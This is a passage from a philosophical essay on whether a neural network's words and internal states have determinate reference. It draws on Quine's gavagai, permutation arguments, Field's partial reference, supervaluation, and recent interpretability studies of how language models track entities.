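These results count against the parts reading only if sharing an index means being the same thing. As with the human counting tests, we can make the parts reading fit as well as the rabbit reading by letting a shared index mean that parts belong together and letting N count groups of parts. Changing the foot's index then puts the foot in a second group, so N should rise to 2. Giving two rabbits the same index merges their groups, so N should fall. A similar adjustment works for stages if a shared index means that two stages belong to the same rabbit's life.

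We have to adjust our interpretation of other words too, as we did for a human language. For example, if we store "brown" for an index while the camera shows only the rabbit's foot, and the network later prints "brown" for the rabbit's ear, we have to interpret "brown" as applying to every part of a brown animal.

By disabling a network's components one at a time, researchers could find out whether a single mechanism assigns indices to rabbits, houses and cars alike, which they could not learn by questioning a speaker. If so, simplicity would favour the ordinary reading, because the parts reading needs a different relation for each kind of thing. But the parts reading still predicts the result of every intervention.

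### Why permuted readings survive every intervention

A permutation preserves identity and number, so a permuted reading needs no adjustment to the index or the counter. Let π swap Flopsy with Paris and leave everything else in place. Flopsy was white yesterday and is muddy today, and we copy the network's activity from yesterday into the network today. It prints "Flopsy is white". On the ordinary reading, we have made the network represent Flopsy as white, so it should print a sentence that is true if and only if Flopsy is white. On the permuted reading, we have made it represent Paris as the π-image of something white, so it should print a sentence that is true if and only if Paris is such an image. The printed sentence satisfies both predictions.

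The result holds for every intervention:

1. After an intervention, the network's physical state determines what it does next, or how likely each output is. How we read the state makes no difference to this.
2. A reading predicts that the output will fit the content of the state that the intervention produced.
3. The permuted reading changes the content of states and outputs by means of the same mapping.
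4. So an output fits a state on the permuted reading exactly when it fits on the ordinary reading.

We could also intervene on the world by painting Flopsy blue. The network's state would change, but it would not change if we painted Paris instead. The permuted reading also predicts this, because painting Flopsy makes Paris the image of something blue and painting Paris does not.

Even a complete set of experimental results would fit both readings equally well. The experiments show that Flopsy, not Paris, affects the network through the camera. If Lewis and Devitt are right that a causal constraint can fix reference, this fact may make the ordinary reading correct. But no experiment can show that reference has to follow causation. If neither causation nor naturalness nor anything else constrains reference, there is no fact about which reading is correct.

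Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies", and reports that philosophers increasingly combine use with information. Combining them does no more to rule out the rival contents considered here than either principle does alone, because a state that correlates with the ordinary content correlates equally well with the rivals. A thought log cannot rule them out either. It might contain an entry stating that the network judges that a rabbit is in view, but the entry is in English, and a Quinean can ask what "rabbit" refers to there.

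### Tracking objects in language models

Some language models contain something like the toy network's tracking index. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models short descriptions in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then told the model to swap the contents of R and S and asked what Box R contains. Earlier researchers had found that models mark a box and its contents with a shared pattern of activity, called a binding ID. Oh and Demberg wanted to know whether a model rewrites its whole record after the swap, or keeps the original pairs and applies the swap only when it answers.

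Oh and Demberg studied attention heads, the components that bring information from one place in a text to another. In one Gemma model, they replaced the attention patterns of a small group of heads with patterns from a text that mentioned Box S before Box R. The model would otherwise have answered "sock", but its score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. As a control, they used patterns from a text with different objects but the boxes in the original order, and the score for the new object rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry something like an address for a place in the text, not the object itself. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads answered 89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of the same size. They conclude that the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap when it retrieves the answer.

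Changing the address changes which object the model names, so the address plays part of the role of an index. But none of the tasks in these texts require the model to count rabbits or to say whether an ear and a foot belong to the same one. The evidence also fits the possibility that the addresses stand for places in the text rather than for animals. Experiments with pictures or with several descriptions of one animal might help decide which they stand for.

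*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a further difference from the toy network. The researchers gave models a text about seven boxes, with instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and trained probes on the model's activity just before it answered a question about one box. Probes for whether an object was in that box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which of all the boxes an object was in were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. These figures are for CodeLlama-13B and cover only objects that the text had mentioned. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once it reaches the question, rather than updating a representation of the boxes as it reads.

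The experiments also showed that the model handles "remove the jar" with a tag that suppresses the word "jar" globally, instead of taking the jar out of one particular box. This finding correctly predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed. Someone who saw only the model's correct answers might have thought it kept a running record of lasting objects, but the experiments gave good reason to reject that description.

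Binding IDs may not be a single mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in another Gemma model, the position-based mechanism got worse at handling items in the middle of a text as the number of items grew from 3 to 20. Such findings narrow down what a model's internal states do, but they are equally compatible with those states referring to whole rabbits, groups of parts or permuted objects.

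### When several explanations pass the same test

The toy network had labelled parts, so we knew in advance what each one did. Researchers have to discover what the parts of a trained network do, and two studies from 2025 suggest that the usual tests often leave several answers possible.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every circuit, meaning any part of the network that might do the task on its own. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or".

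They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for units that could hold the intermediate values. One way to compute exclusive or is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms passed the interchange tests perfectly, and there were 159 ways in all to match them with parts of the network.

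Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

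Méloux and colleagues knew every connection in the small networks, so they did not lack evidence in the ordinary sense. But their results do not rule out a fact about how a network works. Even if several circuits could each do the task alone, we can still ask which ones the intact network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to justify leaving parts of the network out of an explanation. They also compare the problem to rival formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and allow that the choice between explanations may remain partly underdetermined.

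They also adopted a convention that left one kind of rival out of the count. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout a network gives another consistent reading, in which some gates change their names. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1. If low means 1, it computes "or", because its output is low when either input is low. The researchers treated such swaps as trivial, but swapping 0 and 1 permutes a domain with two members. The thousands of explanations they did count differ over which algorithm the network runs and where, so they are additional to any permuted readings.

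Researchers who compare a network with an algorithm translate between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They usually require this translation to be linear, which roughly means that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any limit on this translation, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, at least for interventions that exchange activity between runs. The proof assumes that we could list all the possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

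Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task they were tested on. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm used the order of the names to work out who receives it. With a complex enough translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in untrained language models with random connections. This was possible because the translation, rather than the network, had effectively learned the task.

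An untrained model obviously isn't using the algorithm, so there is a fact about whether it is, and the unrestricted test gives the wrong answer. When Sutter and colleagues tested the translation on names absent from its training, accuracy was low, so testing on new cases can expose some false matches. Linear translations also followed the model's performance more closely as it learned. This makes them seem more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that judgement formally.

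Requiring a simple translation resembles Lewis's preference for natural meanings, but it limits only how we divide up the network's activity and leaves open what in the world the resulting variables are about. Even if we find, with a perfectly linear translation, which direction goes with the variable "rabbit", we can still assign that variable to rabbits, their parts or their images under π.

### Whether language models refer at all

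All of this assumes that a network's states and outputs are about something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' outputs are not about anything. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes, which they think language models lack.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main examples are ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that. But most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention helps determine what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and speakers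 need attitudes that connect their words with the conventions of one of them. These attitudes can be implicit, so speakers need not be able to describe them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack such attitudes because a model breaks text into fragments, which need not be meaningful words, and learns to predict the next one. They add that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true of the code a model first assigns to a fragment, but later processing depends on context. In the experiments with boxes, for example, the state that goes with a word also reflects what the word is paired with. The initial coding is therefore not enough to support their argument, though a state can vary with context without being an intention.

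Several philosophers think that a model can instead inherit meaning from the people whose words it learned. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen rely on shared linguistic practice. Suppose Lucy first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, which credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano because she got his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models also learn words with a history of meaningful use, and that this history may be enough for reference.

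Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by citing Kripke's remark that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I am no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention must be very undemanding, since few people could describe it, and that they see no clear argument that a language model could not have one. This seems a fair answer, because the aardvark example shows that intending to use a name in a new way can break the connection with its earlier use, but not that keeping the connection requires a further intention.

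Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold instead that a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so a model's information under that name may have no main source. If the main source were a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. A causal theory would have to take the current conversation into account as well as the training.

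Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but still produce meaningful copies of meaningful pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning only because it reproduces a meaningful text accurately, whereas a language model responds to statistical patterns. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the English* texts differed from the English ones only in meaning, a model trained on them would have the same connections and outputs as one trained on English.

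English* could be English under a permutation, and the example shows that a model's connections alone do not fix what its words refer to. But someone who thinks reference depends on history can accept this, since the two models learned from people who used their words for different things.

The appeal to intentions has a similar limit. Sita's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the cricket bat because her concepts of the two are already about different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain implicit attitudes in terms of inner units that correspond to words and model their meanings, but these units are as open to permuted readings as a network's states. If something makes Sita's concept refer to bats rather than undetached bat parts, a model that gets its words from speakers like her might inherit that determinacy, but only as much of it as those speakers have.

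## Partial reference and supervaluation as models of indeterminate content

If reference requires experience and an artificial neural network has none, no fact would settle what the network's words refer to. A word can be indeterminate between two similar things or among all the things there are, and sentences containing it may or may not still be true or false. Philosophers describe such cases using partial reference and supervaluation, which they developed mainly for outdated scientific terms and vague words.

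### Newton's "mass"

The American philosopher Hartry Field introduced partial reference in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). A term partially refers to each of several things when no fact determines which of them it refers to. His example was the word "mass" as Isaac Newton and his followers used it.

In Einstein's theory of relativity, two quantities resemble what Newtonians called mass. A body's rest mass is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass increases with its speed relative to the observer. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true of rest mass. No quantity fits both beliefs. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that "mass" partially referred to both quantities and determinately referred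 to neither.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| "A cannonball at rest has more mass than a musket ball at rest" | True | True |
| "Momentum is mass times velocity" | False | True |
| "Mass is the same for every observer" | True | False |
| "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer" | False | False |

So Newton was right about cannonballs and wrong about the combination in the last row, even if nothing settles which quantity he meant. We have to read "mass" the same way in both halves of the last row, because the sentence would be true if "mass" meant relativistic mass in the first half and rest mass in the second.

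Lewis accepted that this kind of indeterminacy exists and called it moderate, because the rival interpretations have much in common. He thought it arises when people introduce a word by a description that two things fit about equally well. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field treats ordinary vagueness as a special case of indeterminacy. For example, nothing settles exactly which atoms are part of the thing "Clinton's body" refers to.

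In 1974 Field extended partial reference to Quine's examples. On this account, "rabbit" partially refers to rabbits, to their undetached parts and to their stages. Someone who accepts Quine's argument can therefore still say that the word is connected to the world, and can use this connection to explain which sentences are true.

### Truth on every admissible interpretation

An interpretation is admissible if no fact about what the words mean rules it out. Under supervaluation, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate in truth value. The philosophers Smith and Brogaard call this the standard framework for vagueness in expressions that refer to single things, and trace it to work by Bas van Fraassen in 1966 and Kit Fine in 1975.

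"Kilimanjaro", for instance, could refer to any of many overlapping masses of rock that differ by a few stones at the foot of the mountain. "Kilimanjaro is in Africa" is true on all these interpretations, but "This stone is part of Kilimanjaro" may be true on some and false on others. In that case, neither that sentence nor its negation is determinately true. "This stone either is or is not part of Kilimanjaro" is still determinately true, because it is true on every interpretation.

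### Three readings of a network's state

The network with the camera used the word "gavagai" when a rabbit was in view, and attached a tracking index to each region of the image. Suppose it has no experience, and that three readings of its states and words are admissible. On the first, "gavagai" applies to rabbits and "same" means identity. On the second, it applies to undetached rabbit parts, and "same" means being parts of one rabbit. On the third, it applies to rabbit stages, and "same" means being stages of one rabbit. Each reading interprets number words so that things to which "same" applies are counted once.

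Flopsy has been sitting alone in a field for some time. The first four sentences below belong to the network, and the last three are ours. We treat our own words as determinate for this example.

| Sentence | Rabbits | Undetached parts | Stages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A gavagai is here" | True | True | True | Determinately true |
| "Exactly one gavagai is here" | True | True | True | Determinately true |
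| "This gavagai is the same as the one here a minute ago" | True | True | True | Determinately true |
| "Exactly two gavagais are here" | False | False | False | Determinately false |
| The network's "gavagai" applies to rabbits' ears | False | True | False | Indeterminate |
| The network's "gavagai" applies only to things that last longer than a moment | True | True | False | Indeterminate |
| The network's "gavagai" applies to just one thing now in the field | True | False | True | Indeterminate |

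The network's sentences all have determinate truth values here, although we can't say determinately what its word applies to. A larger vocabulary might exclude one of the readings. If the network also had a word for ears and rejected "Something is both a gavagai and an ear", the parts reading could face the same difficulty as in human languages.

We have to vary the readings of "gavagai" and "same" together. As in the counting tests, if "same" always meant identity, "Exactly one gavagai is here" would be false on the parts reading, and the sentence about a minute ago would be false on the stages reading. Neither sentence would be determinately true, even though the network produces both in just the right circumstances. So an admissible interpretation has to be a reading of the whole vocabulary at once.

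Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, illustrates this coordination with the name "Billy". It may be indeterminate whether "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, and indeterminate whether it refers to the Eiffel Tower. But it is determinately false that it refers to both, because every admissible interpretation assigns it just one thing.

### Determinate truth without determinate reference

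Permutations can make the reference of terms as indeterminate as possible while sentences keep determinate truth values. In a domain containing only Flopsy the rabbit, Rover the dog and Paris, there are six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place. If all six resulting interpretations are admissible, the name "Flopsy" refers to the rabbit on two of them, to the dog on two and to the city on two. On each interpretation, "is a rabbit" applies to whatever "Flopsy" refers to and to nothing else. So "Flopsy is a rabbit" is true on all six, and "Rover is a rabbit" is false on all six.

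The general proof uses the permutation theorem:

1. Start with an interpretation I of a domain that has at least two objects. Let the admissible interpretations be those that we get from I by permuting the domain in every possible way.
2. By the theorem, each sentence has the same truth value on all these interpretations.
3. So each sentence is determinately true or determinately false.
4. Suppose that a name refers to *a* on I, and let *b* be any other object. The permutation that swaps *a* and *b* gives an admissible interpretation on which the name refers to *b*.
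5. So the name partially refers to every object in the domain and determinately refers to none.
6. Suppose that a predicate is true of some objects but not all. For any object, some permutations put it among the things the predicate is true of, and others leave it out. So there is no object that the predicate is determinately true of.

The exceptions are predicates that are true of everything or of nothing, such as "is identical with itself". If we choose the permutations separately for each possible circumstance, as Putnam did with cats and cherries, the sentences also keep their truth values in all of those circumstances.

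### Whether such a system lacks anything else

A network whose words had indeterminate reference in this way could still produce true sentences, make mistakes and correct them. Donald Davidson would have said that it lacked nothing important. Williams (2012) explains in *Davidson on reference* that Davidson thought the function of reference is "exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences" and accepted that no fact settles what our words refer to.

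Most people find this incredible when they apply it to themselves. Williams describes someone who holds up a red ball, points at it and says "That red ball is shiny". On Davidson's view, "that red ball" might as well refer to the Taj Mahal. But Williams thinks disbelief alone is a weak objection to a philosopher who seriously holds the view. It is weaker still against someone who holds the view only about networks, because few of us are confident that a network's words refer determinately.

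Indeterminacy may also threaten understanding, since some philosophers think that understanding a name involves a belief about what it refers to. A person can believe that "Kilimanjaro" refers to a huge mountain-like mass of rock in Africa, because all the candidates fit that description. But for a permuted name, a description would have to fit every object in the domain to be determinately true of the referent. Williams takes this objection seriously but thinks we can answer it by coordinating the interpretation of thoughts with that of words. On the interpretation that makes "Flopsy" refer to Paris, the system's belief about the name's referent is also about Paris.

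Vann McGee, another American philosopher, pointed out that if "Flopsy" refers to Paris, then in a possible circumstance where the rabbit exists but nobody ever founded the city, the name refers either to something that doesn't exist or to something other than Paris. The second option conflicts with the common view among philosophers that an ordinary name refers to the same thing in every possible circumstance. Williams replies that the evidence for this view consists mostly of judgements about whole sentences, such as "Aristotle could have died at birth". The permuted interpretations give those sentences the same truth values, so these judgements can't count against the interpretations.

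### Why "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true on every reading

It may seem that a network could refute all this by printing "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits." But "refers" is one of its words, so we have to vary its interpretation with the rest. Take the permutation that swaps Flopsy with Paris and leaves everything else alone, including words. On the permuted interpretation:

- the expression "'rabbit'", with its quotation marks, still stands for the word
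- "rabbits" applies to Paris and to every rabbit except Flopsy
- "refers" connects the word "rabbit" with those same things

The sentence is therefore true, as it was on the ordinary interpretation. For the same reason, "'Flopsy' refers to exactly one thing" is determinately true, although there is no one thing that "Flopsy" determinately refers to.

Williams says that a defender of inscrutability can, without embarrassment, use "refers" according to a simple rule, on which "London" refers to London, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and so on. This use does not describe the relation between words and the world that a theory of content is supposed to explain. McGee, in *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, discusses a parallel distinction that Field drew for truth. On one conception, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" holds merely because of what "true" means. On the other, a sentence's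 truth conditions result from how speakers use their language. A network that accepts "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" may have learned the rule for "refers" even if its words have no determinate relation to rabbits.

### Reasoning from one moment to the next

Williams's own objection concerns inference. Take two permuted interpretations, one on which "Billy" always refers to the Taj Mahal and one on which it always refers to the Great Wall of China. A third interpretation follows the first until noon and the second afterwards. At every moment, it gives each sentence the same truth conditions as the other two. If an interpretation only has to get whole sentences right, the third is admissible too, and no fact settles whether "Billy" keeps its referent from one moment to the next.

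This matters because reasoning takes time. According to the logician David Kaplan, an argument containing words such as "now" is valid if its conclusion is true in every single context in which its premises are true. By this definition, "It is now five o'clock, so it is now five o'clock" is valid. But a person who took an hour to draw the conclusion would go from a truth to a falsehood. Williams concludes that a particular piece of reasoning is logically good only if it has a valid form *and* its words don't change what they apply to along the way. His argument then runs:

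1. Some pieces of reasoning are determinately good, such as "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female."
2. Determinately, reasoning is good only if its words keep their referents throughout.
3. If permuted interpretations are admissible, combinations that change from one permutation to another are admissible too.
4. So if permuted interpretations are admissible, words never determinately keep their referents, and no reasoning is determinately good.
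5. So the permuted interpretations are not all admissible.

In reply, the philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that we should assess beliefs a person holds at the same time, not successive judgements. Williams answers that context can change without any time passing. He invents a word, "blig", which refers to the main connective of the sentence it appears in, such as "and", or to the Taj Mahal if there is no connective. The sentence "Blig is the Taj Mahal" is true, but joining two copies of it with "and" produces a false sentence.

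Accepting permutations would undermine less than Williams's conclusion may suggest. Under the combined interpretation, the argument about Annie and Jen never has true premises and a false conclusion, because each sentence keeps its ordinary truth conditions before and after noon. A network whose words changed referents at noon would therefore reason just as reliably as before. Williams allows that its arguments could keep other merits, such as having premises that entail the conclusion. But the usual explanation of why deduction is reliable, that the argument has a valid form and its words keep their meanings, would no longer apply.

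Someone who thinks that experience fixes reference for people but not for networks can accept this consequence for networks. Williams considers his first premise undeniable, but he has human reasoning in mind. Applied to a network without fixed reference, his argument shows that the network would also lack any reasoning that is determinately good in his sense.

The objection need not apply when a word has only a few candidates, such as rabbits and their stages. A theory that leaves so few candidates must already include some constraint beyond interpreting whole sentences correctly, and that constraint may also exclude interpretations on which words change referents arbitrarily. Williams suggests that Lewis's preference for natural referents could be such a constraint if we apply it to the rule that assigns referents in different contexts. A rule that assigns "Mopsy" a rabbit stage in one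 context and a rabbit part in the next is less natural than one that always assigns the same stage.

### Deciding which interpretations are admissible

Supervaluation determines what follows from a set of admissible interpretations, but not which interpretations belong in the set. This is easy to overlook with "mass", because we can describe the two candidate referents in the terms of modern physics and take the meanings of Newton's other words for granted. With a network, we have to interpret every word and state at once.

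The permutation proof has the same limitation. It starts from one interpretation and shows that all its permuted versions give sentences the same truth conditions. If the original interpretation makes "Gavagai" true when it is raining, so do the permuted versions. To prefer interpretations that make the sentence true when a rabbit is present, we need a reason to think that this is what it means. The proof therefore assumes that sentences have determinate truth conditions and doesn't explain why they do.

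Different theories of content give different sets of admissible interpretations. If only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter, all permutations are admissible. A causal constraint would exclude Paris but leave a rabbit's parts and stages. Naturalness might exclude permutations altogether. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, considers naturalness the best reply available to philosophers who start from the meanings of sentences and work back to words. But he argues that it fails unless some fundamental properties emerge only in large, complicated things, which many physicalists would not accept.

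A defender of phenomenal intentionality faces the same question. To say how indeterminate a network's words would be without experience, she needs to know what the remaining facts can determine about their content. She therefore needs a theory of content for systems without experience.

### Mild and massive indeterminacy

Indeterminacy can vary in how many things a word might refer to, and in how many sentences lose their truth values. These do not always increase together:

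| Case | Candidates | Sentences without a determinate truth value |
|---|---|---|
| "Kilimanjaro" | Many overlapping masses of rock | Those about its exact boundary |
| Newton's "mass" | Two quantities | Some of the laws of his physics |
| The network's "gavagai" | Rabbits, undetached parts and stages | None in the examples above |
| Names under all permutations | Everything in the domain | None |
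| A zombie's belief, according to Pautz | Round things, saucers of mud and much else | Potentially almost all |

Lewis and Williams would call permutations the radical or extreme case, because a word's candidate referents have nothing in common. Yet permutations leave fewer sentences without a determinate truth value than the mild indeterminacy of "mass" does.

The "massive indeterminacy" that Pautz ascribes to zombies is worse in this respect. He thinks that without the evidence of experience, nothing would rule out the interpretation on which a zombie reaching for a round thing wants a saucer of mud and believes that one is there. If the round thing is a ball, the zombie's belief is true on the ordinary interpretation and false on the deviant one, so no fact settles whether the belief is true, in addition to what it refers to.

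If experience only rules out permuted assignments of reference and candidate referents that are always present together, the sentences of a network without experience could still be determinately true or false. If experience is also needed to settle which circumstances make a belief true, the truth values of those sentences would be indeterminate as well as their reference.

That second result is hard to accept for the network with the camera. The network produces "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and not when mud or a ball is, and researchers can check this by changing what is in front of the camera. Pautz could reply that a correlation does not amount to a belief, and that no theory has yet explained why a state represents the rabbit and not the light that reaches the camera. This is a good reason to doubt that we know how the network's sentences get their truth conditions, but a much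 weaker reason to conclude that "Gavagai" might just as well mean that there is a saucer of mud in the field.
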